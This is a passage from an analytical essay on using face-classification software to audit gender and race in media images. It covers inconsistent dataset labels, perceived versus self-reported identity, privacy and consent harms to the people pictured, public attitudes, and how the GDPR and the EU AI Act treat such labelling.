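Non-binary people have no particular look, so an annotator who chooses "non-binary" is only judging that someone looks androgynous. A non-binary person with a beard will usually get the label "male", and a woman with cropped hair might get "non-binary". A higher count would therefore not necessarily be more accurate. Girrbach and colleagues leave the category out for much the same reason, and concede that this contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets. An auditor who wants to count non-binary people has to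 ask them or rely on what they have said publicly.

Some critics would give up gender labels altogether. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman and his co-authors want technology companies to use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead. Two systems had given Scheuerman, who is a man, different gender labels.

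Feature labels describe what is visible in a picture. They work well for some questions, such as whether every woman an advertiser shows wears heavy make-up. They don't show how many women appear, though readers may treat them as gender labels. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, examined 202,599 celebrity images labeled for 40 attributes. "Wearing lipstick" and "male" had a correlation of −0.79, so counting lipstick in these pictures would give a rough count of women.

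### The same racial categories in four datasets

Racial categories are less stable than gender categories. Developers often use the same few names for them, which makes their datasets look interchangeable. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether labels such as "White" and "Asian" mean the same thing across datasets.

Khan and Fu chose four datasets with equivalent labels for Black, White, Asian and South Asian people: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. Several news audits used race classifiers trained on FairFace. Khan and Fu trained the same type of neural network on each dataset, then ran every classifier on all four. Each classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' labels, so comparing the classifiers is a way to compare how the annotators assigned race.

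| Classifier's training data | Faces | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The classifiers had a good deal in common. Even in the worst case, when the BFW classifier was used on FairFace images, its predictions matched the dataset's labels for 64% of the faces, while guessing among four equally common categories would be right only 25% of the time. The mismatches could have occurred even if the two sets of annotators agreed about race, because BFW's 20,000 photographs show only 800 people, and the classifier may not have been trained on anyone similar to many of the faces in FairFace.

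Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. On FairFace images, classifiers trained on parts of a single dataset had an average kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the four trained on different datasets. On RFW images, the figures were 0.75 and 0.73. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain conflicting rules for assigning race. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the differences are small and LAOFIW was an exception. The three parts of a dataset also share its gaps, so if the dataset contains no Ethiopians, none of its parts will either.

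Their next, more convincing test used BFW and RFW, which contain several photographs of each person. The classifiers agreed on almost every photograph of some people and disagreed repeatedly about others. If the disagreements were random, most people would have a few disputed photographs. Bad lighting or odd angles are unlikely to explain this pattern.

Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that agreement was high for Black faces because every dataset included only a narrow range of Black people. To test this, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, choosing two widely separated groups from each category's home region.

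| Region | More consistent group | Kappa | Less consistent group | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |

If chance agreement is one in four, these scores mean that any two classifiers gave the same label to about 97% of the Korean faces but only 51% of the Balochi faces. The classifiers didn't consistently label Filipinos Asian and often disagreed about the race of Ethiopians, though geography would put Filipinos in the Asian category and Ethiopians in the Black one. Khan and Fu conclude that the categories rest partly on stereotypes, which leave out people who don't look typical. They suggest that many of the photographs may come from the United States, where most people of African descent have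 roots in West or Central Africa.

Khan and Fu collected the faces by hand from travel photography and pictures of public figures and festivals. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the individual scores are rough, but the gaps within each pair, from 0.31 to 0.49, are too wide for chance alone to explain. The test may understate the problem for audits because it left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom the human coders of the LAION images found especially hard to tell apart from White people.

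If a sports site replaced photographs of Gambian runners with ones of Ethiopian runners, it would show just as many Africans, but an audit might report a smaller share of Black people. The size of the drop would depend on the classifier's training dataset. Mickel (2024) shows that ill-defined racial categories can affect datasets and model performance.

### Choosing what to measure

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers can't settle such problems by finding better categories, because "race" has several meanings. The paper adapts a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth that pairs each meaning with the questions it suits.

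| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Ask an open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Ask people to choose from a list | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race, from appearance | Ask an observer for a first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public |
| Observed race, from interaction | Ask an observer who has also heard the person's speech or name | Discrimination in housing and at work |
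| Reflected race | Ask people what race others take them for | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Record skin tone, hair texture and similar features | Discrimination, economic inequality |

A person's race can differ depending on which dimension of race is measured, and it can change over time. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which how people described their own race changed with their class position or after an arrest. They also cite a comparison of five ways of measuring race, each of which gave a different picture of inequality. They therefore ask researchers to say which dimension they are measuring and why, and to measure more than one if possible.

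They also warn against reducing race to physical features. They note that observed race and phenotype are in effect the same in computer vision, because software can use only visible features.

Many audits compare perceived race with self-reported race. A classifier assigns perceived race, but the US census has asked people to state their own race since 1960. Before then, census interviewers decided. Suppose 20% of a country's residents call themselves Latino, and observers looking at photographs perceive 60% of them and 1% of everyone else as Latino. If a newspaper pictured Latinos in exact proportion to their share of the population, 12.8% of the people pictured would be perceived as Latino (0.6 × 20% + 0.01 × 80%). An auditor who compared this with the census would wrongly report a shortfall of about seven points.

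Ash and colleagues' conclusion that two news outlets under-represented Hispanic people has this weakness, in addition to the classifier errors. To fix the weakness, researchers could have the same annotators label photographs of a random sample of residents, so that both figures measure perceived race. Comparisons between two outlets are safer because the figures for both already use perceived labels.

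### The argument from the audience

Auditors have a good reply to much of this criticism. They usually count faces because they think pictures affect viewers, and a magazine reader responds to how the models look without knowing how they identify. AlDahoul and colleagues' film posters changed viewers' beliefs about race, although nobody told the viewers how the actors identified. Hanna and colleagues likewise recommend using observed race to study discrimination. Girrbach and colleagues add that although race has no basis in genetic variation, it exists in people's minds and affects how they treat one another, which is a reason to study the visual cues people associate with it.

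Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, define a gender label as a "prediction of a casual observer's report of their perception". They used computer-generated faces, which have no gender of their own, and their human observers gave consistent answers. They observe that people likewise see the Venus de Milo as female and Michelangelo's David as male. Similarly, unless the text of a children's book mentions a character's race, researchers can only measure how the drawing looks to readers.

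This argument works for audits of what pictures show to strangers. But it sets a higher standard, because the auditor has to measure how the audience perceives the people pictured, and the labels usually come from people outside that audience.

### Whose perception do the labels record?

An audit that relies on FairFace's race labels assumes that readers of the *New York Times*, viewers of Fox News or children in a library would classify faces by race as the Mechanical Turk workers did. Khan and Fu cite research that casts doubt on this assumption. People's own racial identity affects how they classify others, and observers agree less about faces that are neither Black nor White. The categories also vary between countries, so Americans might see someone as Black when Brazilians would not. An auditor in São Paulo using a classifier trained on American judgements would measure how Americans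 would classify the people in Brazilian media.

Auditors often can't find out who the annotators were. Park and He note that the documentation of the celebrity collection has little information about who assigned the gender labels or how they settled ambiguous cases. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) urge database makers to explain the history of their categories and their own position in applying them.

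Majority votes also hide disagreement about a person's race. Suppose 60% of an audience would see a particular woman as Latina and 40% would see her as White. If three members of that audience were chosen at random, the majority would label her Latina about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and White the other 35%. Either way, the dataset would contain one definite label, and a classifier would be trained to place her wholly in one group. Recording her as 60% Latina and 40% White would describe the audience better. An auditor could estimate these percentages by recruiting more coders from the publication's own readers and reporting how they split.

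The argument from perception also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Girrbach and colleagues doubted many of FACET's gender labels because they looked unintuitive on inspection. Some are probably slips, but expert annotators assigned them, and a few may record what those annotators saw. If researchers discard every label that surprises them, they will end up measuring their own perception instead of the annotators'.

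### What viewers already know

Viewers also have more information than the face alone. A news photograph has a caption, often with the person's name, and a television drama has accents, families and a plot. Judging race with this information is closer to what Hanna and colleagues call observed race from interaction than to a first impression. A viewer who reads the surname "Hernández" under a picture may see a Latino man where a classifier given only the cropped face would assign "White". The audience argument therefore supports labelling the whole picture with its caption, but gives little support to labelling cropped faces.

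The difference is greatest for famous people. Most Americans who see Kamala Harris on the news know that her father came from Jamaica and her mother from India. A classifier that assigns only one race to each face must leave out part of this, and might choose a different race from one frame to the next. Many people who see a picture of the singer Sam Smith know that Smith is non-binary, so the label "male" would match neither Smith's identity nor what those viewers know.

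A small group of people accounts for nearly half of the faces in cable news. An auditor can look up what people this well known have said about themselves, as Hong and colleagues suggested for race. These self-descriptions record the person's identity and are also a better guide than perceived labels to what informed viewers believe. The auditor would then need perceived labels only for people who aren't well known.

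However, looking people up can bring back the assumption that gender is fixed. A database with one gender per person would list a trans actor as a man in every film he had made, including those in which he played women before he came out. That would be right for counting the actors who got work, but an auditor counting the characters audiences saw would need the gender of each role, which is in the script.

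Perceived labels are also the wrong measure of who gets hired. Suppose a studio casts ten Black actors, and viewers take four of them for White. The correct count of Black actors hired is ten, which the studio can find out by asking them. Perceived labels would give a number closer to six, which better measures how many Black people the audience sees.

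## What harm can classification do to the people pictured?

A perceived label that suits an auditor's purpose still describes a real person, who will probably never hear about it. Suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a woman holding a placard at the front of a protest, and an auditor includes it in a count. The auditor publishes a total, such as "women were 31% of the faces", but may also have a file with a row for this woman, giving the address of the picture, the position of her face and the labels "female", "Middle Eastern" and "20 to 29". The auditor may also release a classifier that other people can use for their own purposes.

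Critics of face classification often object to the total count, the data file and the classifier together. Separating these objections helps because deleting the file doesn't address harm caused by the count.

### Being called the wrong gender

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people by phone for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). They recruited the participants, three of whom worked in technology, through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres. They described uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robotics, and asked the participants to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong.

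All 13 participants had serious concerns about automatic gender classification, and none could think of a benefit for the people it was used on. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. (The paper also lists one of the last three among those who thought it would be worse.) Some said they could correct a person but not a machine. Others said people think of computers as objective, so a machine's label would feel more authoritative. One participant would conclude that the machine was stupid, while another, who called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts", saw no reason to have robots add to it.

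Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are, and they were reacting to imagined software. *Decoding faces* (Beretta, Voto and Rozera, 2024) used software that misgendered survey participants on purpose. In the preliminary results, many participants strongly agreed that being misgendered by a machine is worse than being misgendered by a person. But those who agreed also tended to agree that it is better. Beretta and colleagues treat these answers as consistent, but it is more likely that some participants misread the questions.

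In a media image audit, nobody tells the people pictured how the software classified them, so the labels can't insult them directly. They might still find out if the auditor published their picture as an example or if the file leaked. Hamidi and colleagues cite research that links misgendering with stigma and poor mental health, but that research is mostly about how people treat one another face to face.

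Reporting only totals can still offend people. Non-binary readers of a report that divides everyone into women and men may reasonably conclude that they don't matter, even if the report calls its labels "perceived gender."

### Using a face without asking

Four of the 13 participants also objected that software would classify people without their consent, an objection that applies equally whether or not the labels are correct.

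Researchers who collect pictures from the web rarely ask the people in them for consent. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024) states that nobody notified the people in its dataset or obtained their consent, and calls this standard practice for web image collections. *So-Fake* (2025), a study of forged social media images, gives the usual justification that the posts were public and the researchers had no contact with the account holders. According to *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), the practice persists mainly because research ethics rules class publicly available data as "minimal risk".

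The person in a picture often isn't the one who made it public. *Flickr Africa* (2023) acknowledges that people in public Flickr photographs usually didn't take them. The team therefore shared links instead of copies, so that a photographer who deleted a picture would also remove it from the dataset. That protects the photographer, but the person pictured usually can't delete the picture.

A minister at a podium expects the press to photograph and discuss her, so her consent matters less than that of many other people in the news. A child rescued from a flood didn't choose to be in the news. A murdered man's parents may have given a newspaper his portrait so that readers would remember him, and might be appalled to learn that researchers had used it to label his race. For protesters the worry is more practical, because a file that combines their faces with dates, places and perceived race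 is a partial list of who attended.

All these dangers come from collecting and storing the pictures, not from the published percentage. Leaving such people out would reduce them, but an audit without children couldn't show whether a newspaper pictures Black children mostly as victims.

Auditors can't realistically ask everyone pictured for permission. Hong and colleagues found 306 million faces in cable news and didn't know the names of most of the people. *So-Fake* instead lets people ask for their pictures to be removed. But *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) points out that an opt-out means little to people who don't know they are in a dataset.

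### IBM's Diversity in Faces

The best-known example of this problem is Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for about a million photographs of faces that IBM released in January 2019. The annotations included facial measurements, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender. *Gender Shades* had shown that IBM's gender classifier did badly on darker-skinned women, and IBM wanted to help researchers build face software that worked equally well for everyone.

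The photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under certain conditions. Raji and colleagues note that neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to be part of a face recognition dataset. Many learned of it only after an NBC News investigation later that year. A Creative Commons licence deals with copyright, so it can give the photographer's permission to copy a picture but not the consent of the people in it.

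IBM meant well, but making its dataset diverse required including more people, and more kinds of people, which made the intrusion larger. Unlike a typical media audit, IBM's project produced face-level annotations in order to share them. An auditor who wants only a percentage has no further use for such annotations once the count is finished and checked.

### Treating race as a fact about the body

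Software that labels race from a face may encourage people to think that race is a physical property, like height. Even a total for a whole set of images can have this effect. A reader who learns that "software found that 62% of the faces were White" may assume that the software detected a physical property, when it imitated the judgements of the people who labelled its training pictures. *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) cites critics who compare such classification to the colonial practice of "reading race onto the body".

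Some researchers have tried to use racial categories without naming them. In *InclusiveFaceNet*, Ryu, Adam and Mitchell (2018) trained a network at Google to distinguish four racial groups, using web pictures of famous people. They then reused what it had learned in a smile detector, whose accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.0%. The finished detector does not output anyone's race, and the paper calls the groups only "Subgroup 1" to "Subgroup 4".

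This protects the people who later use the smile detector, but not the famous people whose pictures trained the network. It also hardly avoids treating race as bodily, since the project assumes that faces look different across races. The paper explains its improved detection of "big lips" by calling the mouth a racially salient feature. The method is also no use for an audit, because nobody could act on a finding that Subgroup 3 was missing from a magazine.

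Careful wording helps. The phrase "faces that coders would probably call White" is clumsy, but it makes clear that somebody made a judgement. But readers can still misuse a carefully worded total. For example, someone could quote the link that Girrbach and colleagues reported between people labelled Middle Eastern and crime-related captions as evidence about who commits crimes, although it describes only which pictures and captions appear together.

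### Surveillance and targeting

The strongest fears in Hamidi and colleagues' interviews were about other ways people might use gender recognition. One participant imagined cameras checking people's gender at the door of a public toilet. Another feared that a government would use the technology to exclude transgender people from its jobs.

Face-level data can help someone harm the people pictured, unlike a published percentage. Hamidi and colleagues report that researchers built a face recognition dataset from transgender people's YouTube videos without their knowledge or consent, and that other work by the same researchers described hormone therapy as a possible means of disguise. Similar thinking appears in other teams' research. *From language to algorithm* (2024) reviews 50 papers on gender and face recognition and finds that only seven consider trans and non-binary people. Those seven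 make questionable assumptions, including some about "gender deception".

Efforts to include more people can also directly aid surveillance. Raji and colleagues describe a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, through sources such as security cameras and a national face database. They cite it as an example of pursuing better representation by ethically questionable means.

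How much an audit adds to these dangers depends on what the auditor makes and releases. Someone who runs the FairFace model over a year of advertisements gives the police nothing new, because anyone can already download it. Training a better classifier is riskier. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier can label a person's perceived race from the whole body, in a box as small as 30 pixels across, so it might also work on images from a poor security camera. They also stored labels for about 200 million pictured people and had a vision-language model describe each one, including details such as clothing and surroundings.

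The researchers require anyone who wants the labels or the classifier to request them and acknowledge the ethical concerns. The paper's example pictures have blurred faces or are AI-generated substitutes. Controlling access mainly stops casual misuse, because the underlying collection consists of public web links and the paper explains the method, so a well-funded agency could build its own version.

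### From gender to character and sexuality

Engelmann and colleagues list studies that claim to infer much more private things from faces, including sexual orientation, political views and personality. *Automated Inference on Sociopsychological Impressions of Attractive Female Faces* (2016) asserts that software can tell law-breakers from law-abiding people by their faces, and cites an earlier study by the same researchers. But a classifier could separate the two groups using incidental differences between their photographs, such as lighting, clothing or expression.

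Software that infers sexual orientation from images of people can be dangerous whether or not it is accurate. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man it wrongly labels gay may be in as much trouble as one it labels correctly.

Developers often warn against misuse of their software, but an employer can use it and ignore the warning. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a system that infers "apparent personality" from a face, and cautions that its output reflects other people's impressions and shouldn't inform high-stakes decisions. Media auditors give much the same caveat when they write of "perceived" gender.

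An audit that counts women doesn't infer anyone's sexuality, so its total and gender labels don't cause this harm. The stored embeddings might, because someone else could label them for sexuality or criminality instead of gender. Embeddings like those Hong and colleagues used can also identify individuals, so anyone with the file and a photograph of the woman at the protest could search the file for her.

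### What do members of the public accept?

Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 3,745 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which they chose partly because its workers label many face datasets. Some participants read that a company was using software to analyse social media portraits in order to choose product advertisements. Others read that the software was analysing job applicants' photographs to help decide who was suitable. Participants rated whether each of eight inferences was acceptable, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), and gave a reason for each rating. The researchers used "fair" for some people and "reasonable" or another adjective for others, but the choice of word made no significant difference.

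People's ratings depended on what was being inferred and what it would be used for. Inferring skin colour got an average rating of 2.9 for advertising and 4.2 for hiring, while inferring whether someone was likable got 5.0 for advertising and 5.2 for hiring. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that most people find it impermissible to infer skin colour in hiring, but an average of 4.2 is only just on the impermissible side of neutral.

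Among people who objected to inferring skin colour for advertising, 41% mentioned harm such as discrimination in their written reasons, and only 11% said that software couldn't infer it. For gender, the most common objection in the advertising scenario was that software couldn't infer it (33%). More accurate software might therefore satisfy some people who object to gender labels, but few who object to skin colour labels.

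A newer survey used samples chosen to match each country's population by age and gender. For *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (2024), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues questioned 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. These are some of the average ratings, on the same scale:

| What the software infers | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
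| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Skin colour | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Emotional expression | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Beauty | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Intelligence | 5.1 | 4.9 |

People disagreed more about skin colour than about anything else, both within and between countries. Across all the inferences, 53% of the reasons participants gave were favourable in Kenya, compared with 31% in Japan. *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (2022), by the same research group, found that competence in AI had no effect on the ratings, so knowing about the technology may not change people's minds much.

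In both scenarios, a company uses the label to decide something about the person in the photograph. An auditor makes no such decision, so people might mind an audit less. *Face Recognition* (2024) summarises surveys in which people were open to police use of the technology if it had a demonstrable public benefit and privacy safeguards. But none of these surveys covered counting faces in the media. The averages also barely reflect the views of the people with the most at stake. Only 0.4% of Engelmann and colleagues' participants, about 15 people, gave a gender other than male or female.

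### The lessons of *Saving Face*

People who audit face software need pictures of faces to test it, so they can end up doing what they criticise others for. Raji and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Gender Shades*, examined this problem using their own audit. They assembled CelebSET, a test set with 20 pictures of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally into darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they used it to test services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. They identify two considerations for designing an audit and three ethical tensions, meaning conflicts between worthwhile aims.

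The scope of an audit matters because companies seem to fix what auditors test and neglect the rest. On gender, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which earlier audits had named. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, whose gender classifier had not been publicly audited. On age, the gap was about 29 points for Microsoft and Amazon. Similarly, if an audit counted only pictures, a newspaper could add pictures of women without quoting more women.

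Raji and colleagues also warn that auditing a task can make it seem acceptable. They think gender classification can do harm even when the label is correct, for example by promoting stereotypes. This applies more strongly to media audits, because the auditor classifies people in pictures that perhaps nobody had classified before, rather than testing classification that a company already sells, as a software auditor does.

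A well-designed audit also examines processes, not just results. Studies of tax compliance in Australia and Malaysia found that companies paid more tax when auditors checked how they prepared their accounts, not just the accounts. Raji and colleagues looked at which celebrities Clarifai's and Microsoft's services could name, and found that 75% of those Clarifai could name were White, compared with 37% for Microsoft. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this. A media auditor can similarly ask editors where they get their pictures and which ones they reject.

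The first tension is between privacy and representation. A balanced test set needs as many pictures from a rarely photographed group as from a common one, so each picture of someone in the rare group is more likely to be used. Raji and colleagues say a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET as one of a White celebrity. The counts in their table give a ratio of about eleven, because the source collection had 338,896 pictures of White people and 29,613 of Black people. Media auditors avoid this problem when they count people, because they include whatever the outlet published. They face it when coders check the software, because measuring its error rates requires enough faces from each group.

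Auditors have to put each person in a category to compare groups, which also conflicts with intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for the way that belonging to several disadvantaged groups creates experiences that no single category captures. CelebSET had equal numbers by gender and ethnicity, but its lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and its darker-skinned men 41, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to age. Media audits have the same problem. Separate totals for women and for Black people don't show how often Black women appear, and a total for Black women still leaves out age, disability and class.

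Auditors must also weigh transparency against overexposure. If they publish their test pictures, others can judge the audit's limits, but companies can train their software on those pictures and make the test worthless. Naming companies puts pressure on them, but can also lead them to restrict access to their software. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos, another audited company, put its service behind an expensive paywall. Publishers could likewise block the programs that auditors use to collect pictures. In a media audit, though, the greater risk falls on the people pictured. Publishing every face with its label would let other researchers check the work, but would also make the labeled faces available to anyone.

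Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit can be a reason to stop using a product but can't prove that the product is acceptable. A count of faces has the same limitation, since groups can appear in equal numbers and still be portrayed unequally.

### The harm of not counting

Refusing to classify people can also harm them. If nobody records who appears in the media, an editor can dismiss a complaint about exclusion as one reader's impression. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues made this argument in the title of their 2021 paper on the shortage of demographic data, *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*.

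Leaving out demographic labels limits what researchers can learn. Hong and colleagues had good reasons for not labelling race, but this meant they couldn't measure what share of the faces in a decade of American cable news were Black. Girrbach and colleagues argue that the lack of demographic labels was a major barrier to finding the source of AI models' biases. Researchers had widely blamed the training pictures, but for a collection as large as LAION-400M, this was mostly an assumption until someone labelled the people in it.

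Measurement can also lead to improvement. The best evidence of this in *Saving Face* is the small gender gaps at Microsoft and Amazon, though the comparison isn't an experiment, and Clarifai may have lagged for other reasons. There is less evidence that counting changes what media producers do.

The case for accepting the risks of classification is stronger for some groups than for others. Classifiers recognise most women and, in many tests, most Black people, so an audit can document their absence. Non-binary people face the same risks or greater ones, but the results have no category for them. If the software labels a transgender woman male, she is counted as a man. An audit based on appearance does little to make non-binary and transgender people visible, so it is not surprising that Hamidi and colleagues' participants saw no benefit.

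An auditor might also get evidence about who appears by asking people or by having coders look at a small sample, so the reasons for counting don't necessarily justify using software.

### Is it enough to publish totals and delete the rest?

A cautious auditor could process each picture, add its labels to a running count and then delete all the data about individual faces, including the downloaded pictures, the cropped faces, any written descriptions, the embeddings and the labels. An auditor who kept the embeddings could still use them to recognise people.

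Deleting the stored file removes most of the danger it poses, because nobody can steal, demand or repurpose a list of protesters that no longer exists. Deletion is less effective if the auditor used a commercial service, as An and Kwak did with Face++, because the company may keep its own copies of the pictures.

Totals can also reveal how individuals were classified when the groups are small. If an audit of a village newsletter reports that one of the 40 people pictured at council meetings was "Middle Eastern", anyone with the back issues can work out who was given that label. Auditors can avoid this by merging small groups or withholding small numbers, but then the rarest groups disappear from the results, and these are often the groups whose exclusion most needs documenting.

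Deleting the faces also limits accuracy, because nobody can then discover that the software mistook women in helmets for men, or rerun the count with a better classifier. A reasonable compromise is to keep a random sample for checking, under tight control, and delete it after a fixed period. If 6,000 of 306 million faces were kept, as in the cable news study, about one in 51,000 would remain on file. The proportion would be much higher for a small magazine, and an auditor who wanted separate error rates for rare groups would have to keep more of their faces.

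Several objections still apply after the auditor deletes the data. The auditor still used people's faces without asking, even if only for a fraction of a second. Deletion gives people who worry mainly about consequences a reason to change their minds, but not people who think this use is wrong in itself. The published table still has only two genders and may still give the impression that a camera can detect race. Any new classifier also remains a concern unless the auditor deletes it or never releases it.

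Deletion also depends on trust, because the woman at the protest can't check whether the auditor has erased her face and probably doesn't know that the auditor had it.

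## What do laws and technology companies permit?

The woman with the placard can't check what an auditor did with her face, but a regulator or a court could. How much the law protects her depends on where the auditor works and which label the software gives her.

Suppose a university team in the European Union downloads 100,000 news photographs and runs a classifier that labels each face with a perceived gender and race. The two EU laws that matter most are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of information about people, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which covers AI systems.

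### When is a face sensitive data?

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so the team needs a legal ground for storing it. Biometric data is a narrower category under the GDPR. It must result from technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics, and must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. An embedding from a face recognition network such as FaceNet probably meets this definition, but a picture of a protest and the label "female" don't.

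Even then, the GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when the purpose is to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a shop that sorts customers by gender and age to choose its advertisements. The shop isn't processing sensitive data if it creates no templates for identifying people. The team's gender labels are similar to the shop's.

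Article 9 of the GDPR lists "racial or ethnic origin", but not gender, as sensitive, however someone obtains it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a ruling against Meta in which the EU's highest court held that processing counts as sensitive if it allows such information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct. A research team therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that race classifiers are often wrong, and calling the label "perceived" probably won't help much either.

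Article 9 forbids the use of sensitive data, with exceptions. One is explicit consent, which the team can't realistically get from everyone in 100,000 photographs. Another is for data that people have clearly made public themselves. That exception might cover a politician who discusses her own ethnicity, but not a bystander photographed by someone else.

The remaining exception, for scientific research, has to rest on EU or national law, so the rules vary by country. German law lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if they need it and their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. France is stricter, and its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity can't be based on ethnic origin or race. The French broadcasting regulator nevertheless publishes counts of the people on television whom its coders perceive as non-white.

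Researchers who use the exception must collect no more data than they need and avoid identifying people where they can. In return, the GDPR lets them reuse data that others collected for a different purpose and keep it for longer. They also don't have to notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort. An auditor who publishes totals and deletes the face-level file is in a fairly strong legal position. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, so it wouldn't stop anyone from labelling a murdered man's portrait, though some countries have their own rules.

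### The AI Act's ban on inferring race

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it does not require that the data allow unique identification (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025). Facial measurements that software uses only to guess gender can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

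Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people and infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The team's race labels seem to fit this description, even if the team publishes only totals. The guidelines give software that can "count demographics" by age, gender and ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation, which makes sense because the software has to label each face before anyone can add up the labels. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, appears to read the guidelines as allowing labels used only to produce totals, and lists demographic "attribute estimation" among the practices outside the ban.

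The team might also argue that it predicts how observers would see a person, rather than inferring the person's race. This distinction is scientifically respectable, and auditors have good reasons to insist on it, but it looks weak as a legal defence. One of the guidelines' examples of a prohibited system sorts social media users by their "assumed" political orientation, so the European Commission evidently doesn't think a label has to be accurate, or be presented as accurate, before the ban applies.

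A better argument is that the Act doesn't apply to some research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, shows that the Act still exempts systems built and deployed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The team has a good claim to the exemption for a classifier that it trained for this study and never released for other uses, but not for Amazon's face analysis service, which Amazon built to sell. An advertiser or a campaign group would find it harder to argue that its audit was scientific research. The GDPR applies whether or not a system is exempt from the Act.

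### Labelling a lawfully acquired dataset

The ban itself also exempts the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". Read literally, this describes a media image audit, in which a team labels a collection of images.

The guidelines explain the exception mainly in terms of AI training data. Developers may need to label faces by group to make sure that a dataset represents everyone equally and that software trained on it doesn't discriminate. A newspaper's photographs aren't training data, but an auditor would similarly check whether some groups are missing from them.

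However, the literal reading can't be enough on its own. A company that sorted users' portraits by race to target them with messages could also say that it was labelling a set of images, yet the guidelines clearly treat that kind of sorting as prohibited. The distinction seems to depend on whether anybody uses the labels to treat the people pictured differently. On that view, the audit falls within the exception. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

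The exception covers only "lawfully acquired" photographs, so a team that broke data protection or copyright law when collecting them couldn't rely on it. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them. The Act separately bans AI systems that build face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the web. Counting women doesn't create such a database, but scraping faces and keeping searchable embeddings of them would come close.

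### Gender, skin tone and famous people

The EU AI Act's list of banned traits includes neither gender nor age. The Act also has a second tier of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but subject to duties such as documentation, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also keep software that infers gender or age from faces out of this tier, on the grounds that the GDPR doesn't treat either as sensitive.

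This is how the rules seem to apply to the things auditors measure:

| What the software does | Sensitive under the GDPR | Banned by the AI Act | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels gender or age | No | No | No |
| Labels skin tone | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Labels emotions | Usually not | Only at work or in education | Yes |
| Labels ethnic origin | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
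| Labels race | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the labelling exception |
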